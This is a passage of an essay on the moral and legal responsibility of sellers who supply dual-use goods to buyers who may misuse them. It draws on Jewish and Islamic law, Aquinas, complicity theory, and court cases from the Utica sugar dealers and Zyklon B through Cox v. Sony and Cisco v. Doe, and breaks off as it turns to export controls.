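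The seller's duty weakens once a middleman is involved. The rabbis allowed the sale of frankincense in parcels of at least three manehs, a weight that suggested the buyer was a trader and not a worshipper. Someone objected that the trader would sell it to people who burn it before idols. Abaye replied that the ban on putting a stumbling block before the blind, the biblical image for leading someone into sin, does not extend to giving one to a person who may put it before the blind. Abaye also objected to the sale of the donkey, but the two positions are compatible if the donkey's reseller broke the law by reselling it and the frankincense trader did not.

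For weapons, the identity of the buyer could even reverse the rule. Rav Adda bar Ahabah forbade the sale of iron bars because buyers might hammer them into weapons. In the *Babylonian Talmud*, someone objects that this would rule out spades too, and Rav Zebid narrows the ban to Indian iron, which, according to a note, was used only for weapons. Asked why such iron is now sold, Rav Ashi answers that the buyers are "the Persians who protect us." The iron was still used only for weapons, but the sale became acceptable because of what these buyers would do with them. Sefaria's *Selling Weapons to Violent Regimes* quotes a later commentator who used the same reason to defend arms sales in his own day.

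### Grapes for a winemaker

Wine is forbidden to Muslims, but grapes are ordinary food, so Muslim jurists asked whether a grower may sell grapes or fresh juice to a buyer he knows will make wine from them.

Early Muslim authorities disagreed about selling juice to someone who will make wine from it. In *The Book of Drinks*, a chapter of a major collection of traditions, the eighth-century scholar Ibn Sirin tells sellers to sell juice to someone who will thicken it, but not to someone who will make wine. In Thaqalayn's *Selling Juice and Wine*, Ja'far al-Sadiq, whom Shi'i Muslims revere as an imam, sees no harm in selling to the winemaker, because the seller sells something lawful and the buyer then makes it unlawful. He curses the buyer for doing so. In another tradition, also at Thaqalayn, he says that "we" sell our dates to people we know will turn them into wine.

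Burhan al-Din al-Marghinani, a twelfth-century Hanafi jurist, gave the transformation argument its best-known form in his *Hidaya*. He allowed the sale of juice to a known winemaker because the sin attaches to the juice only after the buyer has altered it. The argument does not always allow a seller to ignore the customer. Al-Marghinani disapproved of selling arms to a known partisan in a civil war, because a sword can be used to do wrong without being altered, and selling him one helps him do it. He applied the same reasoning to musical instruments, objecting to the instruments but not to the wood used to make them.

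Al-Marghinani was more relaxed about arms buyers whose allegiance the seller did not know. He reasoned that they might never use the weapons in the fighting and that most people in a town like Kufa were decent. He therefore applied something close to a use profile to strangers, but not to known partisans.

The *Hidaya* also contains a different argument for leniency. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the school, allowed a man to rent out a house in a country district to a tenant who would sell wine there, reasoning that the tenant sins by his own free choice and so the sin is not attributed to the landlord. His two leading students, Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani, disagreed, saying the landlord was helping with a sin.

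People often treat the two arguments as one. In *Is It Permissible to Sell Grapes to a Winemaker?*, Azam allows a honey seller to supply a customer who makes mead, because the sin does not arise from the seller's own action. Questions on Islam's *Is it permissible to sell grapes to a factory* adds, in explaining Abu Hanifa's view, that the seller has no bad intention and only wants his money. But if the buyer's free choice were enough to clear the seller, it would clear the arms dealer too, because a partisan also chooses freely to fight. Al-Marghinani did not accept that result, so his rule about arms depends on the condition of the goods at the time of sale.

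Ibn Qudama, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1223, rejected the permission. In *al-Mughni* he held that selling juice for wine is forbidden and void when the seller knows the buyer's purpose, either from what the buyer says or from signs particular to him. He relied on the Qur'an's command not to help one another in sin. The sale is allowed if the seller does not know the buyer, or if the buyer makes both vinegar and wine and does not say which the juice is for. Ibn Qudama applied the same rule to selling arms to highway robbers. He and al-Marghinani therefore largely agree about selling a sword to a known criminal, but disagree about goods that need further work.

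*Fiqh of Contemporary Transactions*, a modern Arabic survey, attributes the prohibition that Ibn Qudama supported to the Hanbalis and most scholars. It reports that Sufyan al-Thawri, by contrast, allowed the sale without restriction because God has permitted trade and grapes are clean and useful. A tradition explicitly condemns such sales, though the survey notes that scholars dispute its authenticity. In the version that Lahori quotes in *Ruling on Selling Juice or Items Used for Sin*, anyone who holds back grapes at harvest to sell them to a winemaker "has knowingly entered the Fire." Since the tradition's authenticity is disputed, the case for the prohibition is safer if it rests on the general duty not to assist a wrong.

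The transformation argument has some force, because a grape needs weeks of someone else's work before it is wine, and the buyer can change his mind at any point. It works less well for raw materials that have only one use. The rabbis banned the sale of Indian iron even though the buyer still had to hammer it. In IslamQA's *sale of rotten dates*, a mufti also forbids selling a spoiled batch that is good only for liquor, even though it still needs processing. He rejects the comparison with a knife because knives have other uses. And if a grower has supplied the same winery for twenty years, the remaining steps add very little doubt about what this year's grapes will become.

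A ruling on glass bottles requires the manufacturer to judge each sale but lets its employees go by the overall mix of customers. In *Can I Work for a Glass-Bottle Maker That Sells to Beer Companies?*, Sedick reports that the Shafi'i school forbids a manufacturer to sell bottles to liquor companies at all. An employee may not work for a firm that sells only or mainly to such companies, but working for a firm with mostly innocent customers is merely disliked.

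### Aquinas on swords and usurers

In the *Summa Theologiae*'s article on women's adornment (II-II, question 169, article 2, reply 4), Thomas Aquinas considered whether people who make ornaments sin. He answered that a craftsman sins by making things nobody can use without sin, such as idols, but not by making swords and arrows, which people can use well or badly. He held that making a product most people use badly is not wrong in itself, but he agreed with Plato that the ruler should banish such a craft from the state.

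All of this concerns the product, not the customer. Aquinas took the product's typical uses seriously, though he thought it was mainly the ruler's business to act on them. The reply does not cover a swordsmith whose customer has just said he plans a murder. A better guide is Aquinas's discussion of usury, which he considered a sin (II-II, question 78, article 4). A man who deposits money with a usurer shares his guilt if the usurer has no other money to lend, or if the depositor hopes to profit from the usury. The depositor does not sin if the usurer has other funds and he only wants his money kept safe. Money can be used for almost anything, but Aquinas did not excuse the depositor on that ground. He considered the depositor's aim and whether that particular usurer had other money to lend.

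By analogy, the shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has said he will kill someone would share his guilt, at least if the man has no other weapon. The analogy is less clear if the man already owns knives, because Aquinas's depositor had an innocent reason for going to a usurer, which was to keep his money safe.

### Degrees of complicity

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that a person is accountable for what others do when he intentionally participates in it, whether or not his own part changes the outcome. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part and probably none made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, nobody would be responsible for it.

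Kutz's account of intentional participation fits the airmen well but shopkeepers less easily. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to an announced killer may intend only to make a sale, and may hope that the man calms down. It is debatable whether the shopkeeper is taking part in a murder in Kutz's sense. The sale may still be very wrong, but intentional participation does not fully explain why.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a lower bar in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). For them a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong without wanting it to happen. They grade complicity by how bad the wrong is, how far the contributor is responsible for his own act, how much he contributes, and how far he shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Each of these depends partly or wholly on the dealings with the buyer:

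| Factor | What depends on the product | What depends on the dealings with the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | The worst that anyone could do with the good | What this buyer plans to do |
| Contribution | Whether the good is ready for the wrong or needs further work | Quantity, timing, and any help with adapting or using it |
| Responsibility | General knowledge that people misuse such goods | Whether the seller knew this plan and was free to refuse |
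| Shared purpose | Nothing | Whether the seller wants the plan to succeed |

Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity is sometimes the right choice overall. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the killers fled to refugee camps in Zaire, took control of them and diverted part of the aid. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, knew this and also knew that sick people in the camps needed doctors. Some of its national sections pulled out, and others stayed for a time. Under a flat rule against supplying known wrongdoers, the sections that stayed were simply wrong, but that judgment seems too hasty. On a graded view, their help to the killers was a serious matter that they had to justify, and the patients' need for doctors was a serious justification.

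Other philosophers doubt that a seller should weigh his customers' morals. In *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, MacIntosh defends arms companies that choose their customers based on profit. In his parable, a sniper has wounded a soldier and keeps shooting the comrades who run out to save him. None of them can bring himself to leave. A psychopath in the platoon shoots the wounded man, and the rest can retreat. MacIntosh concludes that a group can benefit from having some members who lack the usual scruples. He also argues that cultures rich enough to buy the best weapons tend, in the long run, to be morally better, so selling arms to whoever can pay advances moral progress.

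Even if wealth is linked to character across cultures on average, a company that has heard a rich buyer say he plans a massacre doesn't need to guess his character from his wealth.

### The same knife, sold twice

Everyone discussed here, except perhaps Plato's ruler, would allow shops to sell knives. A knife has lawful uses, so it passes the Mishnah's test and Aquinas's. Al-Marghinani and Ibn Qudama would let a shopkeeper sell one to a stranger, and neither Kutz nor Lepora and Goodin would find much complicity in an ordinary sale.

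Once the second man has announced the killing, the Mishnah's rule on stated purposes forbids the sale, and so does Ibn Qudama's. Al-Marghinani's treatment of arms also supports forbidding it, because a knife can be used to stab someone without being altered. Lepora and Goodin would find the seller seriously complicit, while it is uncertain how Kutz's principle applies. The clearest argument for permitting the sale relies on a rule based only on the product. IlmHub summarises Abu Hanifa's principle as allowing the sale of any commodity with both lawful and unlawful uses, and gives a knife as the example. A literal reading would permit the sale to the second man, which seems a good reason to reject that reading.

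Two shopkeepers sell the same kind of knife, each standing equally close to a buyer who decides freely whether to kill. Only the second shopkeeper has heard the buyer's plan, so knowledge must be what changes the moral verdict on the sale.

A seller is more responsible if he also helps with the wrongdoing. In the Mishnah, a woman may lend a sieve to a neighbour suspected of breaking the sabbatical year, but may not sift with her. Likewise, a shopkeeper who sharpens a knife for a buyer planning murder acts worse than one who only sells it. Distance can also reduce a seller's responsibility, as Abaye thought it did for frankincense that passes through a trader. But closeness alone does not make a seller guilty, so a shopkeeper who hands a knife directly to a stranger and shows him how to sharpen it has done nothing wrong if he has no reason to suspect the stranger.

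The buyer's free choice is present in both cases, so it cannot explain why the verdict changes. It still matters, because the killer may change his mind and because he carries more of the blame than the shopkeeper. If the customer were a small child who wanted the knife to frighten his sister, most people would hold the shopkeeper more responsible for any injury, since the child is less able to choose. A buyer's free choice can therefore reduce the seller's share of the blame without removing it.

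Other people's harmless uses of knives are no more relevant to judging the second sale than to predicting its harm. Even most of the rulings that permit sales to buyers whose plans are known don't rely on them. Hillel's school relied on a lawful use this buyer could make of the cow, and al-Marghinani relied on the state of the juice when it was sold, so neither needed to consider how often other buyers used such goods lawfully.

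These thinkers disagree more about how much the seller has to know. The Mishnah draws the line at an explicit statement, which is easy to apply but rewards buyers who keep quiet and gives sellers a reason not to ask. OU Torah's *169. Items Designated for Idolatry*, a summary of the medieval jurist Maimonides, confirms that a seller of ordinary goods need not ask an idol worshipper what they are for. Ibn Qudama's rule is harder to evade because it counts signs particular to the buyer as well as his words. The Jerusalem Talmud gives examples of such signs in a dispute over whether the buyer of a dangerous ox could return it. A sharecropper had plainly bought the ox to plough and a butcher to slaughter it, and the rabbis disagreed only about a broker, whose trade revealed neither purpose. A note to the text adds that the price would usually have revealed the purpose, because a trained plough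 ox cost much more than one for meat.

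## What courts ask of a seller who knows the buyer

Courts, like Ibn Qudama, try to establish what a seller knew about the buyer, but they must then decide whether knowledge alone makes the seller liable. In American law, a person who joins an agreement to commit a crime is guilty of conspiracy, and a person who helps someone else commit a wrong can be liable for aiding and abetting it. Both normally require the person to intend that the crime or wrong succeed. A seller who knows a good deal about his customer but only wants his money may therefore escape liability.

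### Sugar, morphine and telephone messages

In the late 1930s several dealers near Utica, New York, sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with the operators of illegal stills. Prosecutors charged the dealers and the distillers with conspiring to evade the liquor taxes, and a jury convicted five of the suppliers. A federal appeals court threw out those convictions. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a seller does not become a conspirator by carrying on a normally lawful trade, even if he knows that others will use the goods unlawfully. He must in some sense promote the venture, "make it his own, have a stake in its outcome." A dealer who sells sugar at the ordinary price has no such stake, because he is paid whether or not the still succeeds.

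The Supreme Court reached the same result in *United States v. Falcone* (1940), for a narrower reason. The jury could have found that some of the dealers knew about the distilling, but no evidence showed that they knew of a conspiracy among the distillers, and a person cannot join a conspiracy without knowing it exists. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether Hand was right about knowledge of the crime itself.

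The seller in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) was a Buffalo drug wholesaler that sold morphine by post to Dr John Tate, who practised in a small town in South Carolina. In 1936 the federal narcotics bureau had warned the company that convicted doctors were buying their supply from it, and that the average physician needed no more than about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was eventually ordering 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, as much morphine as an average doctor would use in 25 to 30 years. The company kept filling the orders and encouraged large ones with discounts.

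The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate, although no document recorded an agreement between them. Justice Wiley Rutledge distinguished the company from the Utica dealers partly by what it sold. Anyone could buy sugar, but the law tightly restricted morphine, and he thought a seller of restricted goods has more reason to notice when something is wrong. He also relied on the fact that the company had supplied huge quantities over several years and stimulated demand for more. He did not hold that every knowing sale of a restricted drug makes the seller a conspirator, and a single casual sale might not have been enough.

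The Court used facts about the product to decide how alert the seller should have been, and facts about the customer to decide whether it was guilty. Morphine's value to hospitals did not help the company's case, because Tate was not running a hospital. The company could infer his purpose from his orders without a confession, much as the Mishnah let a potter infer a customer's purpose from how many jars he wanted.

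A California appeals court tried to organize these ideas in *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a Los Angeles service that took telephone messages for its customers, and he admitted knowing that some of them were prostitutes. An undercover policewoman signed up, hinted broadly that she was a prostitute, and was assured that the service was discreet. A grand jury indicted Lauria for conspiring with his prostitute customers, but the trial judge set the indictment aside, and the appeals court upheld that decision.

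The court held that a jury may sometimes infer from a seller's knowledge that he also intended to further the crime, and it gave three situations in which this is reasonable:

- The seller has acquired a stake in the venture. The court cited an English landlord who let a prostitute use a room for five hours a night at a grossly inflated rent, and so was in effect living off her earnings.
- The goods or services have no lawful use. The court mentioned crooked dice and marked cards sold to casinos.
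- The volume of sales to the buyer is grossly out of proportion to any lawful demand, or sales for illegal use make up a high proportion of the seller's whole business.

None of these fitted Lauria. As far as the evidence showed, he did not charge prostitutes extra, an answering service has plenty of lawful uses, and prostitutes did not provide an unusually large share of his trade. The last point means that assessing the seller again involves a kind of use profile, the share of his trade that comes from criminal customers. If nine-tenths of a locksmith's customers are burglars, he has a reason to want more burglary, whatever he says about any one of them.

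The court also made the proof it required depend on the seriousness of the crime. Prostitution was a misdemeanour, and for misdemeanours the court wanted separate evidence of intent. It thought that an answering service that knowingly carried ransom messages for kidnappers might be guilty on knowledge alone. The same reasoning would probably apply to the garden shop once the customer had said he meant to blow up the town hall. But Lauria is a state appeals court decision, and other courts are free to require proof of purpose even for serious crimes.

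### Two chemicals and a state buyer

Zyklon B was a pesticide that released hydrogen cyanide, used to fumigate ships, barracks and clothing. The Hamburg firm Tesch & Stabenow distributed it to customers including the SS, which used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz and elsewhere. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. They were charged with supplying the gas knowing that it would be used to exterminate Allied nationals.

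The product was dual-use even for this buyer. The camps had lice and typhus, so an order from Auschwitz was not proof of murder, and the defendants said they had known only of the pest control. The case against Tesch depended heavily on testimony from former employees. A bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch recorded proposing to German officers that they kill Jews with prussic acid, another name for hydrogen cyanide. The report never reached the court, so the judges had to rely on the bookkeeper's memory. A stenographer said Tesch had told her in 1942 that people were being gassed with Zyklon B. The prosecution also pointed to the quantities that the camps received.

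The judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the military judges, told them that to convict they had to be sure that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that this firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what the gas was for. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who were hanged, and acquitted Drosihn, but gave no written reasons. The convictions imply that the judges found both men had known of the killings, since the advice required it. The judge advocate had also said that an employee with no power to influence or stop the supply could not be guilty, whatever he knew, so Drosihn's acquittal does not show that he was unaware of the killings.

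In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq with more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in textile dyeing that can also be made into mustard gas. Saddam Hussein's government used mustard gas against Iran and against Kurdish civilians in Iraq. Van Anraat said he had believed the chemical was for the textile industry. The District Court in The Hague rejected this in 2005 and sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. An appeals court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but reduced the sentence by six months.

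The courts convicted van Anraat after finding that he knew Iraq would make mustard gas from his deliveries, and that he at least knowingly accepted a serious chance that it would use the gas. Dutch law treats accepting such a chance as a form of intent, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he wanted anyone gassed. Both lower courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide, however, because the evidence did not show that he knew the Iraqi leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group.

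Al-Marghinani excused the seller of grape juice because the buyer still had to turn it into wine. The courts did not excuse van Anraat on the ground that thiodiglycol still had to be turned into mustard gas, or that dyers elsewhere used it harmlessly. Neither chemical was made specifically for its buyer. For crimes this grave, it was enough for conviction that the seller knew what the buyer was doing and kept delivering, even if he did not share the buyer's hatreds.

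### Wilful blindness

Courts apply the doctrine of wilful blindness to sellers who avoid knowledge that could be used against them in court. The Supreme Court set out the modern American form of the doctrine in a 2011 case about deep fryers, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*.

SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. The American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer was made for sale abroad, so it carried no American patent number, as Pentalpha's chief executive knew. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents but did not tell him that the design was copied from SEB's. He found no problem, and Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam.

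Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, agreed that a company must know it is encouraging infringement to be liable for it. But he held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha had taken such a step by hiding the fryer's origin from the lawyer. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that the Court should not treat it as a substitute.

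Alito's test does not cover a careless seller who should have suspected something, or one who is aware of a risk but does nothing about it. A shopkeeper would probably be wilfully blind if he covered his ears when a nervous customer started to explain what the fertiliser was for, but probably not if he never asked anybody anything, because he would have no strong suspicion to avoid confirming. The doctrine therefore stops sellers from benefiting when they avoid an answer they are fairly sure of, but it doesn't oblige them to start asking. It also bears on any seller's statement about what it believed, such as Nvidia's about diversion to China, because a sincere lack of belief is a poor defence for a seller who arranged not to find out.

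### Terrorists' accounts and cartels' guns

On 1 January 2017 a gunman murdered 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul for the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS). Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, arguing that the companies had aided and abetted the attack by letting ISIS and its supporters recruit and raise money on their platforms, and by recommending ISIS material to users. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

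Justice Clarence Thomas treated the platforms' indifference as a point in their favour. The platforms had given ISIS no special treatment, and their software matched its videos with likely viewers as it did any other videos. According to Justia's summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), creating such a platform is no more blameworthy than creating email or mobile phones, and the relatives had identified no duty to cut off customers after discovering what they were doing. The relatives also could not connect the platforms closely with the Reina attack, and their claim, if it had succeeded, would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

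Thomas left room for a different result on different facts. He wrote that a supplier of routine services might provide them in an unusual way, or that a seller's goods might be so dangerous that supplying a terrorist group would amount to aiding a foreseeable attack, and he pointed to the *Direct Sales* case. This reservation is important for dual-use goods because the Court might treat a seller of explosives differently from a social network, even though most customers use both products lawfully.

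Congress can also make the recipient's identity decisive. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* contrasts the ruling with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court read the ban on "material support" for designated terrorist groups broadly. The supporters wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group to pursue its aims peacefully through international law. The Court upheld the ban as applied to them, partly because help with peaceful work can free a group's resources for violence. Under that statute, a person who knows that the recipient is a designated terrorist group can be guilty even if he wants to support only its lawful activities.

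Mexico's suit against seven American gun manufacturers raised the same problem further down a supply chain. A federal law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, with an exception for makers that knowingly break gun sales laws. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to people supplying the drug cartels. *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, from Just Security, stresses that the exception remains available for better-supported claims.

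In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, accepted that the manufacturers knew some illegal sales were happening, but found this was not enough to support Mexico's claim. Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales. The manufacturers sold mostly to independent distributors, who then sold to dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were making the illegal sales. Kagan drew on Learned Hand's opinion about the sugar dealers to explain that an ordinary merchant is not liable for every misuse of his goods, even if he knows some buyers will misuse them. He becomes liable when he goes beyond selling on the open market and takes steps to promote the crime.

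Mexico also objected to the design of some pistols, which had Spanish names or decorations from Mexican history that the cartels coveted. Kagan replied that such guns might appeal just as well to law-abiding Hispanic Americans. A feature that pleases criminals along with many other people is weak evidence that the maker wanted to help the criminals. Mexico's argument would have been much stronger if the manufacturer had engraved one cartel's emblem at that cartel's request.

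In both suits the plaintiffs could not link the seller to a particular wrong. The social networks dealt directly with ISIS supporters, but the relatives could not tie that service to the Reina attack. The gun makers supplied weapons used in killings, but Mexico could not show that the makers knew which dealers were responsible. Neither ruling settles whether a supplier is liable when it knows exactly who the wrongdoer is and what he will do with the goods.

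### The internet provider and the pirates

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address from which somebody had illegally shared copyrighted work. Cox warned and suspended these subscribers, who risked losing their service after 13 notices. In that time it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified, but a jury ordered it to pay $1 billion.

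An appeals court threw out the damages award against Cox but upheld its liability, reasoning that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe copyright is blameworthy enough. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Neither knowing that a customer will infringe nor failing to stop him is enough to show that intent.

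Thomas recognised only two ways of showing the intent. Either the provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it, or its service was "tailored" to infringement. In 2005 the Court had found evidence of inducement by Grokster, a file-sharing company that promoted its software to people looking for free music. Cox discouraged infringement and sold ordinary internet access, so it had done neither.

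Thomas defined a "tailored" service as one that is "not capable of" substantial or commercially significant uses other than infringement, following the 1984 ruling that let Sony sell its Betamax video recorder. In everyday English, the word means designed or adapted for one buyer's purpose. Thomas's test concerns what anyone could do with the product. It is even more lenient than a test based on the use profile, because a substantial lawful use only has to be possible, even if most customers do something else. A service useful only for piracy would therefore fail even if it were sold identically to everyone, and a system built to one customer's specification might pass if other people could put it to good use.

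The other part of the test, inducement, depends on how the seller behaves. Neither part lets a court hold the provider liable merely for knowing what a particular customer will do. The rule the majority stated is not limited to mass sales, though its description of Cox as serving "the general public" might suggest otherwise.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to this rule. She imagined a provider selling a connection to a company it knows runs a website that hosts only pirated material. She also imagined a provider selling one to a man who says he needs it because a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider would not be liable for either sale. These buyers resemble the man in the garden shop, but the wrong they plan is much less serious.

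Sotomayor would have kept the older law of aiding and abetting, which allows a court to infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. If someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, a court can treat him as having meant to help, even if he would have preferred that nobody got hurt. Under her approach, Cox was still not liable because it lacked such specific knowledge. It could be nearly certain that more piracy would follow, but it did not know who would commit it. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served whole hospitals and universities, and others belonged to regional internet companies with thousands of customers.

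Thomas's and Sotomayor's rules can lead to different results when the seller knows what the buyer is doing. If Cox had learned exactly who was pirating music and kept supplying that customer, Thomas would still have found it not liable, while Sotomayor would have had to consider seriously whether Cox meant to help. Sotomayor's rule better reflects how people ordinarily judge a seller, and she explains well why most suppliers of basic services would be safe under it. The majority's rule is easier for companies to follow, and they don't have to guess how many notices amount to certainty.

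Scholars have also criticised the majority's reasoning. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that it seems to abandon a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which knowledge plus a material contribution could establish liability. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, think the opinion mangles the ordinary meaning of "intent", though they warn critics not to overlook the larger picture. The majority's caution does respond to a real problem. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) points out that the music companies' account of Cox would also fit the electric company, since nobody can share files without power.

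The ruling also has a narrow legal basis. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and Thomas was reluctant to extend liability that earlier judges had created. The ruling does not set out a general theory of what sellers owe to strangers, and it offers little guidance on selling to someone who plans to kill.

### A surveillance system allegedly built to order

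Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has persecuted since 1999, sued the American networking company Cisco in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had designed and built much of the "Golden Shield", a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to identify Falun Gong members, whom they then arrested and tortured.

Sotomayor set out the allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The Chinese authorities wanted a custom system but lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco campaigned for the contract, promised in its marketing to tailor the system to the authorities' objectives, including the campaign against Falun Gong, and called the movement's members "viruses" in internal files. Its engineers in California then built a system that could recognise patterns in how Falun Gong members used the internet, and continued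 to support and expand it. The courts had to assume these allegations were true to decide whether the case could go ahead, and nobody has proved them at trial.

Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, describes the sales very differently. It says Cisco lawfully sold networking hardware and software to Chinese law enforcement agencies, as Commerce Department regulations permitted. If that is all Cisco did, it was in much the same position as any company that sells routers to a police force. The two accounts disagree about whether Cisco supplied standard equipment or built something for persecution, which is the fact that would matter most in judging the sale.

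The Supreme Court did not address that disagreement. The Falun Gong members had sued under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners over violations of international law, and the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, because that is Congress's job and such suits interfere with foreign policy. She also held that the torture statute does not cover people who aid and abet torture. Jackson and Kagan agreed with the result on the torture statute, and only Sotomayor dissented on it.

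The ruling is therefore about who may sue, and for what, under two American statutes. The Court did not find that Cisco's conduct was acceptable, or that building a system for a persecutor is like selling him a standard router, so the decision is not a defence of such a sale. Before the Supreme Court, Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting the abuses alleged. Barrett acknowledged that cases under these statutes often involve heinous acts, and said that the political branches or international bodies might provide redress.

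In 2009, Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled in the South African apartheid litigation in New York. Black South Africans had sued a group of companies under the Alien Tort Statute for helping the apartheid government. Scheindlin decided which claims could proceed largely by examining what each company had supplied.

She allowed claims that IBM had provided computer systems designed to help the government register people by race and strip black South Africans of their citizenship, as well as claims against car makers over military vehicles for the security forces. She rejected claims based on cars and trucks without military features, and dismissed those against banks that had lent the government money. She reasoned that money and building materials can be used for any purpose, whereas a specially designed system may be the means by which the buyer commits the wrong. She contrasted the banks' loans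 with the supply of Zyklon B, the gas that killed the victims.

Scheindlin asked how closely the specific product supplied was connected with the specific abuse. A company could sell a known oppressor a standard payroll machine without being liable for apartheid, but could become liable by adapting a similar machine to run the system of racial passes. Her distinction did not depend on who the customer was, since the same government was buying both the ordinary trucks and the military ones, or on whether computers in general are mostly harmless.

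Scheindlin's ruling allowed a company to be held liable if it knew it was substantially assisting an abuse, but later in 2009 the appeals court required the company to have acted with the purpose of assisting it. The remaining claims against IBM and Ford were dismissed, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. After the Cisco decision, such suits could no longer be brought under the Alien Tort Statute. Her distinction between a customised system and an ordinary good is still persuasive, because nothing in the later rulings shows that it is morally unimportant.

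### Why courts look for special treatment

Courts give the most protection to sellers who supply everyone on the same terms. One reason is that a company that treats a criminal exactly like everybody else shows little sign of wanting the crime to succeed. Another is that checking millions of customers would catch many innocent people. But the protection also covers a seller who knows about one customer's plans and doesn't care.

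Tailoring a product to a buyer weakens the seller's claim not to have known how it would be used, because it is hard to build a system for someone without learning what he wants it to do. An engineer who has spent a year training software to recognise members of a banned religion cannot plausibly say he thought it was for traffic management. Tailoring also makes the seller's contribution larger and harder to obtain elsewhere.

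Unusually large orders are evidence that a seller has without investigating the buyer. Direct Sales, for example, already had Tate's orders from South Carolina in its own records. But a large order is suspicious only in relation to what the buyer could lawfully need. Five thousand tablets a month might be normal for a big hospital, so the seller has to know something about the customer to judge the order.

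A stake in the outcome is harder to define, since every seller profits from selling. The test seems to be whether the seller does better when the buyer's wrongdoing succeeds. Learned Hand evidently meant more than an ordinary price, and the inflated rent in the English case is a clear example. Sotomayor noted that Grokster's revenue depended on heavy use of its software, and most of that use was piracy. Cox, by contrast, charged subscribers for access whether or not they shared music illegally, and the appeals court cleared it of a separate claim because it gained no direct financial benefit from infringement.

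These features make it easier to infer intent, but a seller can be guilty without them. Zyklon B and thiodiglycol were standard products, and courts convicted their sellers because of what the sellers knew and how terrible the crimes were. The rulings come from three countries, involve murder, untaxed liquor and pirated songs, and apply different statutes and standards of proof, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a single body of law. Knowledge counts for much less under the copyright rule than in the war-crimes cases.

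Every seller in these cases was also accused of contributing to something that was already a crime or other legal wrong. If the buyer's plan is lawful but dangerous, the seller cannot be liable for aiding and abetting it, however much he knows. A different doctrine, negligent entrustment, can apply in some of these cases. It can make a supplier liable for giving a dangerous thing to someone he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. A standard example is lending a car to a drunk. The supplier need not want an accident, and it is no defence that other people drive carefully. Some courts are reluctant to extend the doctrine from lending to outright sale, but the federal law that protects the gun industry expressly allows such claims against gun sellers.

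## Export controls: rules for goods, for classes of buyers and for single buyers

Export controls apply before goods leave the country, whereas courts usually examine a sale after somebody has been hurt. The controls make the seller consider both the product and the customer.

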